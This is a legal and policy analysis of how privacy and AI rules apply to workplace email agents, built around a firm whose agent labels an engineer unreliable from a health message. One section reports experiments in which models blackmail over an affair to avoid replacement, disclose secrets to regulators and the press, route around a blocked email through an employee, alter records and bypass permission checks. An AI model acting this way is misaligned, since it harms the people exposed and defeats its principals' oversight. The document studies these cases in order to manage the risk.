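The ICO suggests specifying a purpose for each stage of processing. The firm might build its index so that staff can find work documents. It might then search the index to learn which part of one project is late, and keep notes so that the manager can resume that inquiry the next day. None of these purposes covers storing an opinion about the engineer for other managers to use.

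Holding an agent to a purpose while it works is harder, because the user supplies a goal and the agent chooses the steps. The ICO expects that more capable systems may seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, or reuse information collected for another purpose. If the firm's agent found no explanation in the project channel, it might open the attendance records and then the personnel department's mailbox. Each step would serve the goal, but no person would have decided to use attendance data this way.

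The firm would still be responsible. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". A firm can't check whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one if it learns of the new purpose only from the log. It could instead list the sources the agent may use for each type of question, and make the agent stop and ask before opening any other source.

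The organisations that the ICO consulted disagreed about such limits. Some wanted people to choose an agent's sources in advance and add more once the system had proved reliable. Others preferred to give it wide access from the start, because context improves its answers. They have a point, since an agent that sees only the project channel might attribute a delay to the engineer when the purchasing department's email shows that a supplier delivered late.

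The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. The firm could address both concerns by also giving the agent access to correspondence with the project's suppliers, which is likely to explain a delay, but not to the other employees' mailboxes.

Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, would apply data minimisation to each step of an agent's task as well as to the whole task. When an agent answers email, for example, the grammar check doesn't need the recipient's name, and the sending step needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text.

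### Monitoring guidance and the rules still to come

In *Next steps*, the closing chapter of its report, the ICO says the report should not be treated as guidance or as an account of what the regulator expects. For that, British employers have the ICO's October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, which requires a clearly defined purpose and the least intrusive means of achieving it. Employers must tell workers about the nature and extent of monitoring and the reasons for it, and carry out a DPIA if the risk is likely to be high. The ICO also considers monitoring the content of messages difficult to justify when data about message traffic would be enough.

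The 2023 guidance distinguishes systematic monitoring, which routinely covers all workers or a group of them, from occasional monitoring in response to a specific need. The firm should treat its index as systematic monitoring even if managers query it only twice a year, for the same reason as under California's risk assessment rules.

In May 2026 Britain's ICO (2026) announced that it would write guidance specifically on agentic AI. It also has a legal duty to produce a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) calls arguably the regulator's most significant AI-related instrument so far.

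To prepare these texts, the ICO collected evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the call for evidence is not binding but will inform the code, which the ICO will consider when it enforces the law. Eight of the 30 questions concern transparency and only three concern fairness and purpose limitation, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). One of those three asks for real examples of how organisations decided whether a new purpose was compatible with the old one, so the ICO may not have seen many. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

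The EDPB does not appear to have issued guidelines specifically on agents. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said in December that it would keep assessing agents with its European counterparts.

### What an agent remembers

Besides short-term memory, which lasts for one run, the AEPD describes three kinds of long-term memory.

*Semantic* memory holds facts and concepts, such as the note that the engineer is unreliable. *Episodic* memory holds past events, such as the time a search for absences explained a delay. *Procedural* memory holds rules for doing a task, and some agents rewrite these rules themselves. The firm's agent might add the rule "look for medical appointments when a task is late".

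That rule could do more harm than the note because it would lead the agent to look for health information about everyone in the firm in later searches. It names nobody, so the engineer would not find it by asking for their personal data, and deleting the note would leave it in place. Whoever maintains the agent should therefore review its instructions as well as its stored facts.

The AEPD recommends that controllers consider dividing an agent's memory by purpose, case and user. In its example, a customer service agent keeps every complaint in one store, so someone could extract details of other customers' cases by questioning it. In the firm of 400, separate memory for each project would keep the agent from showing the note about the engineer to a manager who asks about a different project.

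Separation would not remove every copy, because the agent also emailed its proposal to reassign the engineer's work. The software will index that email. A later search could retrieve it, and the agent's opinion would look like independent evidence from a colleague. The AEPD warns about such feedback loops, in which stored output shapes new output and reinforces a mistaken view. The firm could prevent this one by keeping the agent's messages out of the index.

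Mistakes also accumulate within a task. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task comes out right about 82% of the time. The ICO adds that one wrong fact in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions.

The AEPD considers logs a safeguard that can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use the agent. A language model that serves the whole firm receives prompts from payroll, personnel and every project, so its log could become a profile of everyone. The AEPD suggests that a shared component record only where a request came from and what type it was, and that the content go in a separate log for each task. Nobody could then read the whole firm's questions in one place, though an auditor might have to piece several logs together.

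The AEPD calls for strict retention periods but, unlike Italy's regulator on email metadata, doesn't suggest a number of days. The firm will need to set the periods for notes and logs together. If it deletes the note about the engineer but keeps the text of the retrieved messages in a log for three years, it still has a record of the medical treatment.

### The Rule of 2

A language model can mistake text that it reads for an instruction, so an attacker can hide a command in an email. As a minimum protection, the AEPD presents the Rule of 2, which comes from browser security and which several authors have adapted to agents. It concerns three properties:

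1. The agent processes input that nobody has checked for attacks.
2. It can access sensitive information.
3. It can act automatically.

An agent may have two of these properties but never all three. The AEPD gives the example of an email agent that receives messages from anyone, can read the user's sensitive information without restriction and sends replies by itself. Because this agent has all three properties, the AEPD says no one should allow this configuration. If the agent must read both unchecked mail and sensitive information, a person has to supervise its actions. If it must act alone on unchecked mail, it may not have access to sensitive information or personal data.

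The agent in the firm of 400 has all three properties. Outsiders can write to the staff, the agent searches everyone's mail, and it sends proposals without asking. Blocking outside mail would not make its input safe, because an employee could also plant a command. The firm could hardly remove sensitive information from an archive of what 400 people wrote to each other. It would therefore have to control the third property by having a person approve the agent's actions. The AEPD counts changes to long-term memory as actions, so someone should approve the note as well as the outgoing email.

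These approvals would do little to protect the engineer, because the manager who asked about the project would still read about the medical treatment and might well approve the note. The Rule of 2 protects against people who trick an agent, but this agent did roughly what its user asked. The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point that focuses on cybersecurity.

### Health information that nobody asked for

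The ICO expects agents to use or generate special category data in unexpected ways, even when their purpose is unrelated to it. It wants organisations to assess in advance whether this could happen. If it could, they need a lawful basis and a special category exception, and must tell people it could happen. Alternatively, they can restrict the agent's ability to infer and use such data. The ICO doubts that explicit consent will often work.

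A message that mentions medical treatment is health data. Facts that lead an agent to infer an illness, such as weekly taxi receipts from a street with a hospital, can also count. In a 2022 Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests (C-184/20), the EU's Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact have the same protection as data which state it directly. For example, publishing the name of an official's partner can reveal the official's sexual orientation.

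In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court of Justice added that the ban on processing special category data can apply to a whole dataset when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together, cannot separate them at the time of collection, and no exception applies. An archive of 800,000 staff messages certainly contains some health data, so a strict reading of the ruling could prohibit the index.

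It could also prohibit the mail server, and no court is likely to accept that. A court might distinguish storing messages to deliver them from making them searchable by meaning, but the firm would still need an exception for the index. The GDPR has exceptions for duties under employment law and for occupational medicine, but explaining why a project is late fits neither.

A filter that removes health information before it reaches the language model seems to be the best available measure. The AEPD suggests using small language models for this kind of sorting between an agent's steps. Such a filter doesn't need to report or store what it detects.

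If the firm's filter removed the mention of treatment but left the absence, the manager would see that the engineer had missed two weeks for no apparent reason, which would be worse for the engineer than the truth. The filter could instead replace the passage with "authorised absence", provided that the firm's attendance records confirm that the absence was authorised.

### A decision, a profile or neither?

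The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person. Its examples include performance at work, health and reliability. An agent that reads messages and records that an engineer is unreliable is therefore profiling the engineer, whether it records this as a sentence or a numerical score.

If the note is also a decision, it may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The person can then demand human intervention and contest the result.

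The firm would say that its agent only wrote a note and a proposal, and that a manager decides. The Court of Justice weakened this defence in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it for details of her score. SCHUFA argued that only the lender made a decision. The judges held that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to accept or reject a customer.

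The judges in *SCHUFA* were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, the agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know the agency's method. The gap is smaller inside one company, where the employer controls both the agent and the manager, so the employer could argue that *SCHUFA* does not apply. But a manager may know no more than a lender about how the agent reached its result, and the judges' wording does not require two organisations.

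The AEPD explains when an effect is significant, though it doesn't discuss *SCHUFA*. A decision qualifies if it could significantly affect someone's circumstances or choices, have a prolonged effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. Moving the engineer to a job with worse prospects would qualify, but taking away one task for a fortnight probably would not. The EDPB also reads "decision" broadly. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) do not rule out that an online platform makes a decision simply by choosing which content to show someone, especially if the consequences can be serious.

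| What happens to the note | Likely status in the EU |
|---|---|
| It stays in memory and nobody uses it | A profile, but no decision |
| A manager checks it against other evidence, talks to the engineer and then reassigns the work | A profile that contributes to a human decision |
| A manager approves the reassignment without checking | An automated decision, if the effect is significant |
| The agent reassigns the work itself | An automated decision, if the effect is significant |

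The status of the note therefore depends on how people later use it, which the firm can't know when the agent writes it. A manager might rely on it two years later when choosing whom to promote, and by then the firm could not reconstruct the reasons behind the note. The firm would be safer if it barred agents from storing evaluations of staff at all.

A manager's approval also has to be more than a formality. The AEPD asks whether reviewers have the authority to change the result, enough training, information and time, and freedom from pressure by the organisation. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* reports that when the ICO examined recruitment in Britain, it found that human review was often inconsistent or superficial, so applicants faced automated decisions without knowing it.

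The UK has since replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Most of the Act's data protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". British employers can now more freely let software make significant decisions about staff, as long as they inform staff and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved. That would cover a manager who approves a decision without checking it, even though *SCHUFA* doesn't bind British courts.

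The reform keeps stricter conditions for decisions based even partly on special category data. An employer can usually automate such decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. These conditions apply to the engineer's case because the agent relied on a message about medical treatment. To use the new, looser British rules, a firm must be able to show that no health data influenced the result, which it can't do if its agent searches unfiltered mail.

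### How the engineer could find out

The GDPR requires employers to tell people which categories of data they obtain from other sources, and the Court of Justice held in 2024 (C-169/23) that this includes data the controller generates itself. The firm would therefore have to tell employees that its agent produces assessments of them, normally within a month of producing one. But it could do this in a general notice to all staff, so the engineer could learn that such assessments exist without learning what the note said.

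The right of access goes further because it entitles the engineer to a copy. In 2017 the Court of Justice decided that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's exam paper were the trainee's personal data (C-434/16), so the firm can't withhold the note just because it is an opinion. The AEPD wants controllers to design an agent's memory and logs so that they can answer access requests. It thinks these requests may also cover prompts, in which case the engineer might see what the manager asked.

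British law limits the employer's duty to a reasonable and proportionate search. If a firm's agent searched 800,000 messages for a manager in a few seconds, the firm would have trouble explaining why it couldn't do the same for the engineer.

Employees may also be entitled to information from an agent's logs. A Finnish bank employee, who was also a customer, asked who had looked at his account data. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 (C-579/21) that he could learn when and why colleagues had consulted it, but generally not their names, unless he needed them to exercise his rights. By analogy, the engineer could learn what day the agent retrieved the message about medical treatment, and that it did so to explain a delay. The manager's name might stay confidential, although in a small team the engineer could probably guess it.

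If the note led to an automated decision, the firm would also have to explain that decision. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 (C-203/22) that a person may demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* quotes the ICO's draft guidance as similarly requiring "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", so repeating the privacy notice would not be enough. The firm would have to tell the engineer that the medical message counted against them. If the note remained only a profile, the engineer would receive the copy but might have no right to know how the agent reached its conclusion.

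Correcting the note could be difficult, because the firm could say that "unreliable" is a judgement. Under British law, data are inaccurate if they are "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". The engineer's best reply is that the word implies a habit, while the facts show one period of treatment. The ICO gives a similar example, in which a lettings company's AI agent assesses a tenant's reliability from incorrect information. As agents draw on more sources, it becomes harder to find the original error and the conclusions that other agents have drawn from it. The engineer could avoid the argument about accuracy by objecting to the processing, which people may do when an employer relies on legitimate interests. The firm would then need compelling grounds to keep the note.

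### People outside the firm

The archive also contains data about people who never worked for the firm, such as suppliers, job applicants and employees' relatives. They have the same rights of notice and access as the engineer. The ICO warns of "invisible processing" in such cases, because people can't use their rights over processing they don't know about.

Under the approach in the EDPB's draft on web scraping, whether an employer can claim disproportionate effort instead of informing each outsider depends on how it has designed the processing. The claim is fairly strong for a doctor whom the engineer mentions once, because the employer may have no address for the doctor and it would be odd to collect one just to send a privacy notice. It is much weaker for a supplier who receives the employer's emails every week, since adding a link to the notice in the email footer takes almost no effort.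 Where the exception applies, the employer must still protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the notice on its website.

For scraping, the EDPB suggests defining precise collection criteria, filtering out certain categories of data before collection and excluding sources that by their nature contain such data. These measures would also suit a mail archive. The firm could leave out messages to and from doctors, trade unions and the occupational health service. It could also stop the agent from storing notes about outsiders, such as a remark that a supplier's sales representative is "slow to answer". That remark is a profile too, and the representative is even less likely than the engineer to ask for a copy.

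## Experiments in which agents act on private information in email

Researchers have tested what agents do with private information when nobody tricks them, a risk the AEPD's Rule of 2 does not address. In these experiments, an agent with access to a company's mail or files finds something sensitive, such as an affair or a fraud, and can act on it immediately.

### An affair in the company mailbox

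In May 2025 Anthropic published a system card for its Claude Opus 4 model, reporting tests it ran before release. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

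Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the new system had different values.

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers in similar scenarios, this time with an executive having the affair. Nolan (2025) reported the blackmail rates for five of the models in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*.

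| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

These rates don't predict what would happen in a real office. The researchers deliberately limited the models to a choice between failing and causing harm, and acknowledged that real deployments usually offer more alternatives. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

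The model's access was more realistic than its choices. It had permission to open every message it used, so a permission check like Copilot's would not have prevented the threat.

### Blackmail by newer models

Anthropic has since greatly reduced the blackmail rate of its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the safety training of the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model used no tools. When one of these models had an email account and faced a dilemma, it tended to fall back on what it had learned from its original training text, which probably included science fiction about dangerous AI. The models also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

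The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations. The model's average rate of misconduct across three tests, including the blackmail test, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. In situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) also reports that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. A score of zero on a well-known test therefore does not prove to an employer that an agent will keep other secrets.

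Lynch and colleagues also looked for new kinds of failure in models from six developers. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro retrieved a confidential personnel file to help its user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. This kind of failure is probably a greater concern for employers than an agent protecting itself, because the agent only had to help a person who already had a motive.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. For example, a manager might tell such an agent that the personnel department had approved a search. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found that it sometimes worked around broken permission checks, or started other agents with the checks disabled, to finish a user's task. Such cases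 made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, a rate at which a company whose agents produced a million outputs a year could have up to 100.

Coercion by an agent has also occurred outside the laboratory. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a software library after he rejected the agent's code.

### Reports to regulators and the press

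The Claude Opus 4 system card also describes a simulation in which the model managed information for a pharmaceutical company. A user asked it a simple, loosely related question. While answering, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from the US medicines regulator. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to the regulator and a government inspector, and copied in the financial regulator's whistleblower address and the news organisation ProPublica.

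The agent had been instructed to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience even when that conflicted with routine procedures. Subtler instructions produced similar but somewhat less extreme behaviour. Anthropic thought such intervention might be appropriate in principle, but warned that it could misfire if an agent had incomplete or misleading information.

Lynch and colleagues measured unprompted disclosure in 13 newer models, with 20 runs each. The agent worked at an AI company about to publish a reassuring safety result. The agent found an older test that contradicted the result, but the company's leaders reviewed its concern and told it to drop the matter. Another AI system played the agent's colleagues and had instructions never to suggest telling outsiders.

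The researchers counted a disclosure only if the agent itself sent confidential information outside the company without permission. Agents did this in 9 of the 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did it three times, six other models did it once each, and six never did. Each model had only 20 runs, so a model with no disclosures could still have a true rate of up to about 16%. The researchers had also refined the scenario against some models more than others, so they advise against ranking the models by these results.

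The count also leaves out cases in which an agent gets an employee to disclose the information. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. The model then gave a hesitant junior employee a link to the evidence, told her that a person could post it in a channel shared with other companies, and helped her word the post to look like an innocent question. A filter on the agent's outgoing mail would not have caught the post, because it came from the employee.

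In another scenario, a founder closing down his start-up had paid himself $35,000 and wanted to hide the payment from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records to help him in 13 of 20 runs. In other runs, it sent facts from his laptop to the lawyer handling the closure and warned the investors, even though he had told it to stop. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid both actions and call for a refusal.

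Researchers define whistleblowing differently. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WhistleBench, a set of tests in which unrequested reports to a company's own compliance team also count as whistleblowing. Lynch and colleagues would not count these reports, which raise fewer problems in privacy law because the information stays inside the company.

### Private details in ordinary messages

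An agent is much more likely to include a private detail in a routine message than to blackmail anyone. Researchers often judge such disclosures by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*. As *Loose Lips* (2026) summarises it, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. In the firm of 400, the engineer chose to tell a colleague about the medical treatment, but that did not make it acceptable for the agent to tell the manager.

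*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to office agents. Its benchmark has 125 invented tasks in which an agent searches simulated email, chats, calendars and meetings, then writes to someone. Each task normally involves four facts that the recipient needs and four that they should not receive, such as a salary or a colleague's health problem. The table gives results for five of the nine models.

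| Model | Tasks with at least one improper disclosure | Sensitive facts disclosed | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |
| o3 | 32.2% | 13.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.3% | 8.4% | 76.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least, but it also left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models that conveyed more of the needed facts also tended to disclose more of the sensitive ones.

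Models made more improper disclosures when an employee was writing to a superior than when a manager was writing to staff. For GPT-5, the rates were 36% and 24%. Disclosures to a superior are worse for workers because a superior can use the information against them.

GPT-5 also disclosed more when users told it to be thorough. When they listed possible sources as well, without checking them for sensitive material, the share of tasks with an improper disclosure nearly doubled. A manager who writes "check everything" may therefore receive private details without meaning to ask for them.

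Instructing GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced its leak rate only from 27.8% to 21.3%, and the share of needed facts it conveyed fell from 93% to 81%. A prompt that made it consider the sender, the recipient and each fact preserved somewhat more of the useful content, but the leak rate was still 22.1%.

The tasks were synthetic, and every one contained sensitive facts, so an agent doing ordinary office work would probably disclose sensitive information less often. An AI model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 83% to 91% of the time. The benchmark did not cover newer models such as GPT-5.5, which may do better. However, when Fu and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger versions conveyed more useful information but also disclosed more sensitive information.

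### Secrets that people and software keep

A human assistant who reads about an executive's affair while sorting the mail has strong reasons to keep quiet. Employment contracts and the law impose a duty of confidentiality, the employer can dismiss someone who breaks it, and blackmail is a crime. An activity log may contain the same secret, but someone has to read the log before the secret can be used.

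An agent can find a message, judge its significance and pass it on within a single task, perhaps before anyone knows the message exists. It has no job to lose and nobody can prosecute it, so employers have to rely on limits they set in advance.

### Who is responsible?

The employer usually remains the controller under the GDPR when an AI agent discloses personal data, even if nobody there wanted the disclosure. When a person leaks data, the employer can sometimes avoid liability for what that person did. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues out of a grudge. An employer can't treat an AI agent as a separate wrongdoer in this way, because software has no legal personality.

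In 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a company that kept sending a lawyer marketing after he had objected (*juris*, C-741/21). It held that a company can't avoid paying damages just by showing that someone acting under its authority ignored its instructions. An employer would have even less success arguing that its AI agent ignored a confidentiality instruction in its prompt.

The vendor's liability is less clear. A processor is liable under the GDPR if it breaches its own duties or acts contrary to the employer's lawful instructions, but a model's disobedience might not count as the vendor's. The American judge in *Ambriz* thought that Google acted through its technology, which would suggest that it does count. The vendor would answer that it supplied a tool known to make mistakes, and that the employer chose what the tool could access. Either way, the executive can claim against the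 employer, which may then try to recover the money from the vendor.

### Was the breach in the reading or the use?

If an employer lets an agent sort incoming mail by project, the agent has to process the message about the affair to sort it, so reading it could fall within the stated purpose. Using the message to threaten the executive falls outside that purpose and so breaches purpose limitation. The European Court of Human Rights made a similar distinction in *Guyvan*, where an employer used billing records to check on an employee.

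Processing also lacks a lawful basis if it serves none of the employer's stated purposes. It would therefore hardly help the employer to argue that it never adopted a new purpose, on the grounds that it did not want to blackmail anyone and an agent has no purposes of its own in law.

Reading the messages can still be unlawful for other reasons. For example, if the agent could have sorted the mail using only senders and subject lines, opening the messages probably breached the principle of data minimisation.

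Some secrets are also subject to a stricter rule. An affair concerns someone's sex life, and data about sex life, like data about health, belong to a special category. In the Meta case (C-252/21), the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not a company was trying to obtain them. An employer therefore can't defend its agent's reading of them merely by saying that the agent came across them by accident. That defence is stronger for a secret outside these categories, such as a colleague's plan to change jobs, as long as the agent ignores it and stores nothing.

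### When a disclosure is a personal data breach

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. An employee can cause one by emailing a file to the wrong person, because the definition doesn't require an attacker.

When an agent emails private information, whether the employer's security worked should depend on whether the employer had authorised that recipient to have that information. The employer might argue that its security worked because the agent used the account and permissions it had received, but a general permission to send email doesn't authorise every disclosure.

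| What the agent does | Likely a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| Emails a colleague's salary to a supplier | Yes |
| Tells a manager about the engineer's treatment | Yes, if the firm's rules kept health data from managers; otherwise it may be unlawful processing without a breach of security |
| Sends a regulator evidence of fraud that names staff | Probably, because the employer had not authorised it |
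| Privately threatens the executive | Probably not until it tells someone else, though the use is plainly unlawful |

The manager's case could benefit careless employers, since a firm without rules could claim that nothing was unauthorised. But the GDPR separately requires appropriate security, and a firm would struggle to justify giving every manager access to everyone's mail through an agent.

The GDPR's preamble accepts that an employer has a legitimate interest in reporting possible crimes to the authorities, so the employer could have lawfully sent the regulator the same evidence itself. But the employer never decided to send it, and the agent may have included far more names than necessary.

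An employer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people affected. It must document even minor breaches. An unread log entry probably doesn't make the employer aware of a breach, but an employer that never checks its agent's outgoing messages would have trouble showing that it can detect breaches.

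The Court of Justice held in 2024 (C-687/21) that one disclosure doesn't prove that security was inadequate, in a case where an employee of an electronics shop had handed a customer's documents to someone else. But the company has to prove that its measures were appropriate. *CI-Work* makes that harder to prove for employers that let agents send messages unchecked. In 50 tasks as delicate as those in the benchmark, an agent with GPT-5's rate would improperly disclose something in about 14. Because the rates are published, an employer can't easily call such a disclosure unforeseeable.

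### Whistleblower law without a whistleblower

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report certain breaches of EU law that they learned about through work. It defines a reporting person as a "natural person" (a human being), so it would not cover an agent that emailed a regulator on its own. People who work with the agent might still need protection from dismissal.

The directive protects an employee who reads what an agent found, reasonably believes it and reports it through a proper channel. Slavkovik and colleagues ask whether it also protects someone who sets up an agent to send reports automatically. That seems doubtful, because the directive requires reasonable grounds to believe the information was true at the time of the report. Someone who has never seen the information can hardly meet that condition, although they could argue that the system had been reliable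 in the past.

An agent's advice can also lead an employee to lose this protection. In the simulated AI company, the junior employee posted in a channel used by researchers at rival firms. The directive generally protects public disclosure only if the person first reported to an authority and got no adequate response, or if there is an emergency or a reason to distrust the authority. A European employee in her position who had not gone to an authority could lose her job and have a weak claim, even if the agent had raised the matter internally many times.

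The directive requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports, but these would not apply when an agent wrongly accuses someone, because no person made the report. The accused would have to bring a claim against the employer, for example under data protection or defamation law.

Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules for how machines should report wrongdoing. An agent would normally report to the company's compliance staff, and to an independent auditor or a regulator only if the matter was urgent or the internal report failed. Someone would check each report before acting on it. The procedure applies only to wrongdoing by the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. The researchers treat reports about the agent's users as exceptions to confidentiality.

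An internal report is much safer than an email to the press, and companies with at least 50 workers must already have an internal reporting channel. But if an employer tells its agent to report any wrongdoing it finds, an agent booking a meeting would also check the email for expense fraud. This would be monitoring, so the German and Italian rules on works councils and unions would apply.

Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's narrower rules, the agent raises its concern with the user or refuses to continue. This protects employees from constant scrutiny, but it's little use if the user is committing the fraud. An employer could let the agent log its refusals without recording what the tasks contained, and examine a refused task only if there were other grounds for suspicion.

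## The EU AI Act's worker rules and systems that read text

Data protection law governs what an employer does with personal data, whatever tool it uses. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates AI systems. It bans a few practices and sets strict duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that buys an AI agent is normally a *deployer*, which uses the system at work and has fewer duties.

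Three provisions deal directly with workers. Article 5(1)(f) bans emotion recognition at work, point 4(b) of Annex III classifies systems for managing and monitoring workers as high-risk, and Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system. These provisions fit cameras, voice analysis and purpose-built scoring software well, but an agent that reads email can often fall outside all three.

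### Moods inferred from written words

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has banned selling, putting into service or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Taken literally, the ban covers a manager who asks an agent which engineers sound unhappy in their emails.

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, interpret the ban more narrowly. The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't use that term, but the guidelines apply the same limit to the ban for consistency. Biometric data come from physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers a system that infers emotions from how a person types, but not one that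 infers them from what the person wrote. The guidelines' example of text analysis concerns the tone of an article, not a worker's email, but they exclude from the ban any system that infers emotions without biometric data.

The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them. A worker could argue that lawmakers left the word "biometric" out of Article 5(1)(f), and that an employer has the same power over staff whether it analyses their faces or their emails. The employer could reply that the Act's preamble mentions biometric data when explaining the dangers that led to the ban. The employer's argument is probably stronger, since courts hesitate to widen a ban that carries fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

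The distinction produces odd results in meetings. According to the guidelines, an employer may not use voices and images from video calls to monitor a team's emotional tone. But if software transcribes the call and an agent reads the transcript, the employer may get much the same judgement without breaking the ban. Employers should be careful with models that process sound directly, because these may use tone of voice even if the manager asked only what people said.

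The ban would not have helped the engineer in the firm of 400 anyway, because the European Commission does not count identifying sickness, pain or fatigue as emotion recognition. It does count detecting burnout or depression, and says the medical exception doesn't permit general monitoring of stress at work. But this too applies only to biometric data. An employer that searched staff email for signs of burnout would instead have to consider the GDPR's rules on health data.

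One practical reason not to extend the ban to text in its current form is that a language model often has to recognise emotion to understand a message. An assistant infers emotion when it warns a user that a draft sounds angry or reports that the project team is frustrated with a supplier. A sensible rule for text would allow such everyday help but restrict what employers may ask or store about a worker's feelings and how they may act on them.

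### When monitoring is high-risk

Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4(b) covers systems intended to make decisions about working terms, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or "to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, read "monitor and evaluate" as alternatives, so a system that only monitors would qualify as high-risk if it does so systematically. Under the draft, behaviour includes punctuality, responsiveness to clients, patterns of interaction with colleagues and engagement with trade unions. An agent could extract most of these from a mail archive. One of the draft's examples of a high-risk system scores a law firm's associates partly on their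 responsiveness to emails, and the firm uses the score to decide who gets which client matters.

The agent in the firm of 400 did something similar when it called the engineer unreliable and proposed reassigning the engineer's work. The draft treats reliability metrics as personal traits but availability as a neutral criterion, so a scheduling tool that moved a task because the engineer was away for two weeks would fall outside the rule on task allocation. Having a manager make the final decision doesn't affect whether the rule covers a system, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for.

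Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system in several cases, including when it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. One example in the draft is software that compiles attendance records into monthly reports without scoring or flagging anyone. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, so a provider could not claim it for an agent designed to write notes about how reliable employees are.

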